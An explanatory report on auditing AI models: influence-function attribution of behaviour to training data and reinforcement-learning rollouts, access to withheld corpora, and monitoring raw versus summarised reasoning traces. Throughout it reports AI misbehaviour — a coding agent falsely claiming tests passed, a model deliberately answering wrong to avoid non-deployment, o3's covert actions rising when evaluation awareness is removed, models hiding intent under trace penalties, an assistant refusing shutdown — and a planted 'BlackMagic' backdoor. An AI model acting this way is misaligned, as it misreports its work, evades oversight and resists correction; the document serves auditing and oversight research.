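One method was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a keyword score that gives more weight to rare words, and compute gradients only for the 10,000 best matches. At 512 tokens per sequence, computing these gradients takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 52-billion-parameter model. The filter needs the text of the whole corpus but little compute. It is biased because it discards documents that share an idea with the query but few words, and these were some of the most interesting ones.

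The other way was to process many queries together. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the software can compute it once, score it against every query and discard it. All the query gradients have to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them enough to hold hundreds, and scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences. The scan takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, a thousand times as many as one filtered search, so it is worthwhile only with many queries or when the bias from filtering would be serious.

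Storing compressed document gradients removes the need to collect all the queries in advance. This suits an audit, where one finding leads to the next question. Choe and colleagues compared LoGra, which stores these gradients, with EK-FAC, run without stored gradients, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 256 queries and 1 billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC would have taken 11,300 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. At the speeds they measured, LoGra needs about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients, then under two hours to run the queries. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes.

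A billion tokens is a tiny part of a modern corpus, since Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. At the same rates, computing gradients for all 15 trillion would take nearly 890,000 A100-hours, or about $3.5 million at the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote, and the results would fill over 50,000 terabytes. Chang and colleagues used a more compact format that took 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, so 15 trillion would need about 8,000 terabytes. A developer could afford this, but few auditors could, and the computing cost rises in proportion to the size of the model.

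The search by Chang and colleagues may still be the largest published search of a complete pretraining corpus. Recent work has made the tools easier to use. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, stores gradients on disk and can divide the work among several machines. But it does not track the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so it would miss much of the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each document. The method trains the model slightly towards and away from the output in question, then measures how its loss on each training sample changes. It still requires the model's weights and the training corpus.

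### What the searches found

The searches suggest that most outputs have no single source. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that an extra copy of a sequence raises the completion's log-probability by 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. With their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence is therefore uneven, but the top few documents explain only a small part of an output.

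The types of training documents that most influenced a model's output changed with the model's size. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared phrases with the conversation, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters in its training data rather than planning to preserve itself.

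These influences were computed on pretrained models, but the refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The results therefore bear on how the refusal became something the model might say, but they can't show why the finished assistant gave it.

Ruis and colleagues used the method to study whether models look up answers to mathematical problems or work them out. They took two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, it appeared for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

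For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show a method. When the models had to calculate the slope of a line, documents with code or equations for it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others.

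An incomplete corpus also limited what this study could conclude. The models might have relied on rare documents that contained the answers but were missing from the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found answers to reasoning steps in their sample and these ranked low for influence. But they could not rule it out without the rest of the corpus.

A document can state a fact without having much effect on the model. Chang and colleagues used an influence method to search all 365 million passages in their corpus for the sources of 5,415 factual answers. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact among its top ten results 84.5% of the time, against 51.5% for the influence method. They then gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage. The passages from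 the influence method raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, and those from BM25 by 0.83%.

Some of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top result said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded. *Under the Influence* (2026) similarly found, in a systematic evaluation on pretraining data, that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. They may share some other feature with the query, such as its format.

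Rankings also depend on how the analyst normalises the scores. Long or unusual documents have large gradients and can reach the top for almost any query, so most recent studies divide by the size of the gradient. When Chang and colleagues skipped this normalisation, the average gain from a training step fell from 1.95% to 0.04%. An auditor who receives a finished ranking from a developer therefore needs to know how the developer calculated it.

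Influence estimation can search for the training data behind a model's internal units as well as its outputs. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies influence functions to interpretable units, then changes the training data to test the results. An auditor who had found a suspicious feature in an attribution graph could use this approach to look for the documents that produced it.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

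The formula describes a very small change around the final weights. Training from scratch without a document could take a different course, especially if the document helped the model form a new circuit. Several studies before 2023 found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks. One study traced most of the error to two causes: a network has many equally good sets of weights, and developers stop training before the network settles on one.

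Grosse and colleagues instead estimate what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document while a penalty kept its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, their estimates tracked the actual result about as well as a much slower method did. But an auditor would want to know what happens during training, which is harder to estimate, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well their results reflect it.

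Direct checks exist only for small models or small datasets. Choe and colleagues retrained two image classifiers and GPT-2 up to 1,800 times on different subsets of the data. LoGra predicted the results slightly less accurately than EK-FAC and noticeably more accurately than the other methods they compared. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The extra training step that Chang and colleagues used is a weaker check because it measures a passage's effect on a finished model rather than its effect during training.

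However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. Success in choosing training data does not establish that the estimates are accurate either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train on next, and it describes explanation as the distinctive use of these methods.

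An auditor should therefore treat a ranking as a list of possible causes to test. If a whole category of documents scores highly, the developer could fine-tune two copies of an earlier checkpoint, one with those documents and one without, and compare how the copies behave. This takes far less compute than training from scratch and, unlike the ranking, directly measures the documents' effect on behaviour. The comparison wouldn't detect an effect that arose before the checkpoint.

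### Training examples in reinforcement learning

So far, a training example has been a fixed piece of text. Reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, has no fixed corpus. The developer supplies tasks, the model writes attempts at them, called rollouts, and a grader gives each rollout a score, called a reward. The update then makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. "Training example" could therefore mean the task, the rollout, or the rollout together with its reward.

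If the training example is a task, its gradient depends on the model's response. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes that computing such gradients normally means generating new rollouts, which takes a lot of compute. To reproduce the original rollouts, an auditor would also need the checkpoint that generated them, and even then random sampling would produce different text.

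Treating the saved rollout as the example is more practical. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each rollout in the batch the model is about to learn from, and uses the scores to filter out rollouts that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This works during training, when the rollouts and the current weights are both available.

An auditor who arrives later faces a deeper problem. *RL-IF* (2026) explains that most attribution methods assume a fixed set of training data, but in reinforcement learning each update changes what the model writes next, and so changes its later training data. Suppose a grader rewards a false claim that the tests passed. The model makes the claim a little more often, the grader rewards it again, and the habit grows. An earlier method measured a rollout's effect only on a nearby checkpoint, with the batch held fixed, so it would count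 only the first small increase. *RL-IF* tries to estimate the effect over later rounds too.

A behavior may also not trace back to any particular rollout. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy came from examples scattered throughout a set of human preference data, so filtering out the cause would have meant discarding much of the data. The paper's own tests of attribution in reinforcement learning use a concentrated cause that the researchers planted.

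Attribution in reinforcement learning is thus possible in principle, but nobody has shown that it can find the source of a real, diffuse habit in a commercial model. Any attempt would need the rollouts, their rewards, the order of the updates, and checkpoints from throughout the run, so a developer that deletes its rollouts after each update destroys some of the necessary evidence.

### Where the false test report came from

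To find out which data led the coding agent to report a passing test, the auditor would first have to choose the query, f. The auditor could use the log-probability of the false report minus that of an honest one, such as a statement that the agent had not run the test. This is a better f than the probability of the word "passed", which any document about successful tests would raise. In the difference, the effects of documents that make both kinds of report more likely would largely cancel out.

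Before searching any data, the auditor could run the same log through checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. If the false report was already likely at the end of pretraining, the auditor should search the pretraining corpus. If it became likely only during reinforcement learning, the auditor doesn't need to search the trillions of tokens in that corpus.

Each pretraining document about passing tests probably has a tiny score at most, so the auditor would have to add up the scores of all such documents, assuming that their effects are additive. Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence had almost no influence when the phrases related to the completion came before those related to the prompt. Documents that describe a bug fix and then report passing tests should therefore score higher than ones that open with the test results.

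Before estimating influence in the reinforcement-learning data, the auditor should search for rollouts in which the agent claimed that a test had passed without having run it, and check what reward each one received. This simpler search requires the rollout logs and the rewards but no gradients. If the grader often rewarded such claims, the developer could correct the rewards, repeat that stage of training from the earlier checkpoint and measure how often the new model makes false reports. If the developer kept the checkpoints but not the rollouts, the auditor could find the stage at which the false reports began, but not which rewards produced them.

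## Tracing behaviour to training data when the corpus is withheld

The corpus is the hardest input for an auditor to replace, because influence estimation requires the documents themselves and an auditor cannot tell from the weights which ones the developer used.

Copyright is one reason developers keep a corpus private. Authors and publishers are suing OpenAI over the works it trained on, and a list of the training documents would be evidence for them and for others who haven't sued yet. News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by the New York Times and other publishers, reports that in February 2024 the Times asked for a "complete listing of every data sample" in the training datasets.

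Corpora also contain personal data. Four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had used personal information about people in Canada to develop ChatGPT and had kept the datasets, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). And competitors could copy a developer's choice of sources. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes a California lawsuit in which OpenAI treated even the size of one dataset as proprietary and the judge let it keep the figure sealed.

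These reasons for not publishing a corpus are weaker when an auditor would inspect it in confidence, although a developer facing lawsuits may worry that the auditor's notes could become evidence.

### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template intended as a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

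The duty took effect in August 2025, and leading developers were slow to comply. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 public summaries of training data and judged that 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. No summary mentioned any of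 the data sources now disputed in AI training lawsuits.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. It puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the template's top band. Common Crawl is the only dataset it names. The summary lists categories, such as legal and government resources, instead of the crawled domains.

An auditor could not use this summary to trace any behaviour to specific documents, because it identifies none, but it does offer some leads. OpenAI states that it trained Astra on user data from its other products, such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and on synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If Astra claimed that a test had passed without running it, an auditor could check whether the three older models do the same. If they do, Astra may have learned the habit from their text, although all four could also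 have learned it from a common source. The summary doesn't mention rollouts or rewards, so it doesn't help an auditor trace habits that arose in reinforcement learning.

### Substitutes for the corpus

Auditors without the corpus have several partial substitutes, and some of them still need the developer's help.

| Substitute | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | A searchable index of the corpus | The same words occur in the training data |
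| Attribution by fine-tuning | A fine-tuning interface, token probabilities and the candidate examples | Which of those examples affected the fine-tuned model |
| Public stand-in corpus | Weights and public text | What kind of text would encourage the behaviour |
| Retraining without some data | The corpus, training code and a lot of computing time | Whether the removed data caused the behaviour |
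| Search by the developer | The developer's cooperation and a way to check its results | How much text of a given kind the corpus contains |

### Matching the output against an index

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds passages of a model's output in its training data, without gradients or weights. They built it for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes both the weights and the corpus. It works as follows:

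1. Before any search, the software sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.
2. Starting from each token of the output, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the corpus. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones.
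3. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run to estimate how unusual the run is, and keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of output.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them with BM25, the keyword score.

The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer on a server without GPUs, for answers averaging 458 tokens. The index covers 4.6 trillion tokens and fits on 40 terabytes of disk, about a sixtieth of the space per token that Chang and colleagues needed for compressed gradients. At the disk speed Liu and colleagues report, matching a 50,000-token log would take about ten minutes.

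The search takes little compute because it doesn't use the model, but for the same reason it can't show what caused an output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its working, a calculation that ends in 210, appears word for word in the post-training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or worked it out.

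A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

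This tool would work poorly on the false test report. A phrase such as "all tests pass" probably occurs in a huge number of documents, and the tool would show ten of them at random. Matching works better on unusual wording, such as a specific error message the agent had invented.

### Attribution through a fine-tuning interface

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy on them, and the customer can query the copy but never receives its weights. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, use such an interface to estimate influence. In the version for closed models, they fine-tune K copies, each on a different random subset of the examples, and measure every copy's loss on each example and on the query. The influence of example i on query j is the covariance of the two losses:

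I(i, j) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σₖ (Lᵢₖ − L̄ᵢ)(Lⱼₖ − L̄ⱼ)

Lᵢₖ is the loss of copy k on example i, and L̄ᵢ is its average over all the copies. Suppose three copies have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on an example and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on the query. The covariance is 0.02, which is positive because copies that predict the example well also predict the query well. Pan and colleagues show that, for their full method, this covariance approximates the influence formula without requiring a gradient for each document or the inverse of a curvature matrix. In practice they divide the covariance by the spread of the losses, which worked slightly better.

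The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 nano on 5,000 examples of their own, based on multiple-choice questions. In 500 of these, they had inserted the word "BlackMagic" and replaced the answer with a refusal. When the trigger word made the fine-tuned model refuse, the top-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones. The researchers describe this test as, to their knowledge, the first data attribution on proprietary language models, which is true only in the narrow sense that they traced behaviour to fine-tuning data they had supplied.

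In the experiment, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and already had the data they traced it to. A text search for "BlackMagic" would have found all 500 poisoned examples. Pan and colleagues give sample results for the OpenAI models but no success rate. They measured accuracy on a small image classifier, where their method matched or beat the alternatives. But the curve they fitted levels off at 0.16 as the number of copies grows, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

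An auditor cannot use the method on OpenAI's own corpus. They could upload public documents and score those, but the scores would measure how the documents affected the model during the auditor's fine-tuning, whether or not OpenAI had used them. The method is more useful to a company that has customised a closed model with its own data and wants to know which examples caused a problem.

### Public text and fully open models

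For an open-weight model without a published corpus, an auditor can compute influence scores on public text instead. The formula returns a score for any document, including ones the developer never used, because it estimates how the model would change if the document had more weight in training. A high score therefore shows that such text would push the model towards the behaviour, but not that such text caused it.

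The curvature matrix is a further problem because it should describe the loss over the real corpus. If the auditor fits it to public web pages, it may understate how much a change to the weights would damage predictions on private data. Public text is also a poor substitute for the conversations, synthetic data and commissioned examples that developers use, which may well be the source of assistant habits such as the way an agent reports its work.

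Fully open models avoid both problems because outsiders have the weights and the corpus. Liu and colleagues describe the data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.08 billion | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

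The post-training data make up only 0.03% of the total, so outsiders can search all of them with gradients. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 210 hours on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The data also cover the reinforcement-learning stage, but probably as tasks rather than as the model's rollouts.

The Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are similarly open. Their developers had both filed the EU summary by mid-2026, according to the blogger Maynard's count. These summaries matter less to an auditor, because the auditor can consult the data or the recipe for it.

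Findings on open models only partly carry over to closed ones. A finding about how influence works, such as its spread over many documents, could plausibly hold for a closed model, and an auditor could test it there. Findings about which documents caused a behaviour do not carry over, because the closed model was trained on different data. Model size also matters, since Grosse and colleagues found different kinds of influential documents for small and large models.

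Open models are most useful for testing attribution methods. An auditor can add examples of a particular behaviour to OLMo's training data, then check whether a method traces the behaviour back to them. If it fails, its results on a developer's private corpus deserve little trust.

### Retraining with part of the data removed

Retraining the model without the suspect documents is the most direct test of whether they caused a behaviour. Replacing them with unrelated documents keeps the amount of training equal. The models with and without the suspect documents each need several training runs, because two models trained on identical data in a different order will differ somewhat.

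Retraining on a whole corpus takes too much compute to be practical. One pass over OLMo 2's data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8.8 × 10²³ operations, or more than 600,000 hours on the same chip, and tests only one group of documents. Pan and colleagues call retraining-based attribution computationally infeasible for large models and datasets because it requires trying many combinations of data.

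Retraining is practical for the later stages of training. To test their rankings, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 mathematics examples. They then removed 500 to 3,000 of the top-ranked examples and measured how far accuracy fell on 2,000 problems that the model had solved. Accuracy fell further than when they removed LoGra's top-ranked examples.

An auditor of the coding agent could ask the developer to run an experiment of about this size, training a new model without the demonstrations that contain unsupported claims of success. If the new model made as many false reports as the original, those demonstrations were not necessary for the habit, though they might still have contributed to it, because other data can teach the same thing. Training small models from scratch would test pretraining data with less compute, but small models may not have the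 habit.

### Inspection in copyright lawsuits

Copyright lawsuits have already given outsiders access to a closed developer's data. In 2024 lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed terms with OpenAI for an inspection, the first time the company had let an outside party view its training data, according to Futurism. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the protocol, as Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported. *Open AI to show its work*, a forum post that quotes press coverage, gives the main terms:

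- The data stayed on a secured computer in OpenAI's San Francisco office, with no network connection.
- Visitors had to show identification, sign a visitor's log and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They could not bring in phones, computers or cameras, or copy any part of the data.
- OpenAI could lend them a computer for notes, which they copied to another device at the end of the day while its representatives watched.

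In January 2025 the court went further and ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. The judge required a new security protocol and sealed it. In a case against Meta, another court granted authors access to more of the fine-tuning datasets but not to the raw data, which it considered too large to produce without undue burden. Debevoise expects other courts to combine disclosure with security conditions, as the OpenAI order did.

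The New York Times and its fellow publishers had a harder time inspecting OpenAI's training data. They worked in what the parties called a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. The publishers said that they were disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that it shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines.

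The publishers also asked for records of what ChatGPT had written. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after a preservation order in May 2025. In December 2025 OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million conversations with over 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the sample "unusable". An auditor who wants to inspect logs or rollouts would therefore need a preservation agreement before the audit starts.

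These cases show that a developer can open a large private corpus to hostile outsiders without giving them a copy. But a copyright lawyer mainly needs to know whether a text is in the data, and can find out with a word search. An auditor who wants to know how the text affected the model would also need the weights and many fast chips in the same room. The results also stay largely confidential, so other auditors learn little from them.

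Government investigators do not always get to inspect the datasets. The Canadian regulators' report on OpenAI lists no such inspection. It lists the company's written submissions, interviews with staff at its San Francisco headquarters and the regulators' own tests of ChatGPT as users, with public sources for context.

### Searches run by the developer

A developer can also search its own corpus and give the auditor only the results. The auditor describes a kind of document, such as work reports that say a test passed but show no sign that anyone ran it. The developer trains a classifier to recognise such documents, applies it to the whole corpus and returns counts and a few samples.

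A classifier's count of documents in a rare category can mislead. Suppose that 30,000 of 3 billion documents belong to the category, and the classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 27,000 documents correctly and about 3 million wrongly, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents belong to the category. The auditor needs to check a random sample of the flagged documents to discover this.

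The auditor also has to trust that the developer searched properly. The publishers argued that OpenAI was best placed to search its own datasets, and after the results were erased, they spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In September 2024, OpenAI had told the court that it lacked the tools to search its training data efficiently. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content, and that this came out only when a company witness testified in April 2026. Their account of that testimony is heavily redacted. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), and calls the disputed conduct routine in such cases (Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026)). The dispute appears unresolved.

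An auditor could reduce this dependence on trust by adding test documents to the copy of the corpus that the developer searches, without revealing which ones they are. If the search finds 180 of 200 test documents, it probably finds about 90% of similar documents. This check works only if the copy is complete and the developer can't recognise the test documents. The auditor could also test the same classifier by running it on OLMo's public corpus and reading what it flags, but this wouldn't show whether the developer had left out part of its own data.

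## Reading reasoning traces, raw and summarised

Reasoning review needs only the raw trace, not the weights or the corpus. Developers could share the trace with almost no effort, but several leading ones show their customers a summary instead.

### How a model writes a trace and a monitor reads it

A reasoning model writes its trace one token at a time, as it does its answer. The trace sits between an opening and a closing marker, and the answer or next command follows. An agent repeats this cycle after every command.

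Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the trace also serves as a scratchpad. The model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps.

Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning, where the grader scores the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this training as a search for the traces that best help the model earn a high reward. This is a good reason to expect a trace to contain reasoning that the model used. But the grader doesn't check whether the trace is complete or honest, so the trace may leave out any steps the model can do without writing them down.

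A person can read a few dozen traces. For larger numbers, reviewers use a monitor, usually another language model. They give it the task, the record of the run and a specific question, such as whether the agent tried to cheat the tests. The monitor returns a verdict, and people read the runs it flagged. An auditor can do all of this on their own computers with a monitor they choose.

Reviewers need the unedited text because the evidence may be a single sentence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's full paper on the subject by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a cybersecurity test in which the prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge. The model gave a wrong answer, and its trace contained the decision to do so on purpose. The answer alone looks like an ordinary mistake, and it would still look like one alongside a summary that listed only the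 options the model had compared.

Auditors can roughly check whether a trace is complete by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens billed, since developers charge for these tokens even when they hide the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a request whose usage record lists 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the developer supplied a 500-token "raw trace" for that request, most of the text would be missing. The check is limited because the count also comes from the developer.

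### Editing a trace

Reading a trace doesn't show whether a particular sentence affected what the model did next. To find out, a tester can delete or insert sentences in the trace and have the model continue from the altered text.

Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They wanted to know whether evaluation awareness changed how often the model took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it conceals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

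| Edit to the trace | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasoning about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert such reasoning | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The two tests started from different rates, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Deletion and insertion moved the rate in opposite directions, which would be hard to explain if editing simply disturbed the model regardless of what the edit said. More likely, o3 behaved better when its trace treated the situation as a test. If so, ordinary test results make the model look safer than it is.

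An auditor who could only read the traces could have counted how many mentioned a test and compared behaviour in runs with and without such a mention. But those runs might have differed in other ways, whereas editing changes one thing and leaves the rest of the run as it was.

Apollo Research point out that standard black-box access does not allow this, because customers cannot write into the model's reasoning. A developer could allow it without handing over the weights by offering an interface that accepts edited traces. The method would still apply only to awareness that the model writes down, and some awareness is visible only in the activations.

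### What customers see

Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they release, and their practices change from one model to the next. For their comparison in December 2025, Guan and colleagues chose prominent rival models whose APIs returned the full reasoning, which excluded the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they are in use, describes the practices of three American developers. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected raw traces from 12 open-weight models.

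| Developer | What customers see | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries for its closed models; raw traces for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B | *Beyond Training*; Young |
| Anthropic | Raw traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; summaries for the Claude 4 series (disputed) | Guan and colleagues |
| Google | Summaries through the API in 2025; by a later account, only a cryptographic signature there and the full trace in a web console | Guan and colleagues; *Beyond Training* |
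| DeepSeek | Raw traces | Guan and colleagues; Young |
| Moonshot AI | Raw traces for Kimi K2 Thinking | Guan and colleagues |
| Alibaba | Raw traces for open-weight Qwen models | Young |

The sources disagree about whether Anthropic shares raw reasoning traces. According to *Beyond Training*, customers who ask for the reasoning get the raw trace by default, and can choose a summary or only a signature instead. Guan and colleagues state that the Claude 4 series shares only summaries, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) also treats the traces of Claude Opus 4.8 as hidden. Raw traces may be the default only for older models.

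A signature protects the reasoning state between one turn of a conversation and the next. It contains nothing that a reviewer can read.

Auditors may not get a reasoning summary even when the developer offers one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case.

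Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see every token it writes, so its developer has little choice about whether to reveal its reasoning traces. Developers of closed models can choose whether to show traces, and they have given reasons for hiding them.

### The reasons for hiding traces

One reason is that a rival can copy a model by training a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. A raw trace is especially useful for this because it contains the method as well as the answer. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025).

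The risk of copying is a fair reason to keep raw traces from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an auditor, who reads a limited number under a confidentiality agreement and could do so on the developer's premises. OpenAI has let outside investigators read transcripts of its agents' runs.

OpenAI also wants to avoid pressure to make traces look good. If customers could read them, the company would have a commercial reason to train away anything rude, embarrassing or alarming, and the model might learn to leave such things out of its traces. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* supports this concern. When researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in the trace, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

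Guan and colleagues tested more extreme pressure by rewarding a model about the size of o4-mini for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces became far shorter, and some ended up as filler words such as "Weasel". The training sharply reduced monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour. A second model was penalised only for mentioning three topics, and its monitorability fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations.

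These results are a strong argument against training on traces, but not against letting auditors read them. An auditor's reading doesn't change the model unless the developer trains on what the auditor finds. If a developer responded to a critical audit by penalising the passages it criticised, the next model might write cleaner traces without behaving any better. An access agreement could prohibit such training. Keeping traces secret doesn't completely protect them from training pressure either, because training on final answers sometimes affects the traces, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

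Unmoderated traces can also contain unsafe material, such as instructions for causing harm. That matters less for specialist evaluators, some of whom already test models that haven't had refusal training.

### What a summary leaves out

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was. A summary may also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was or add unsupported claims. They leave measuring these losses to future work.

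There is very little direct evidence of how faithful summaries are to the raw reasoning traces, because outsiders never receive the traces and so cannot compare the two. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* observed in 2025 that outsiders had few tools for judging the summaries' faithfulness.

No published study appears to have compared how much misbehaviour the same monitor catches from raw traces and from summaries of the same runs. This is the test that would matter most to auditors. A developer already has both texts, so it could run the test and publish the scores without releasing any traces.

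### Traces compared with actions alone

OpenAI's monitorability study did measure what a reviewer loses without any trace at all. It used 13 evaluations with 24 environments, of three types:

- In intervention evaluations, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model.
- In process evaluations, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solution paths, and the monitor looks for evidence that it followed one of them.
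- In outcome-property evaluations, the researchers can establish independently whether the model misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, for example, the model must have tampered with them.

The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, was given the trace alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. Its score was the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that correctly flags 90% of the runs with the property and correctly passes 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0.

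A monitor's sensitivity is harder to score in intervention evaluations because a model may choose the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose the model picks option D 25% of the time by guessing, and 85% of the time when a hint points to D. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Evaluators can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, so they give the monitor a full sensitivity score if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint.

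The monitors' scores were middling when they saw only actions and answers. They did significantly better with only the trace, and generally did best with everything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small research models. In some of its examples, the trace spelled out a link to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer omitted that link.

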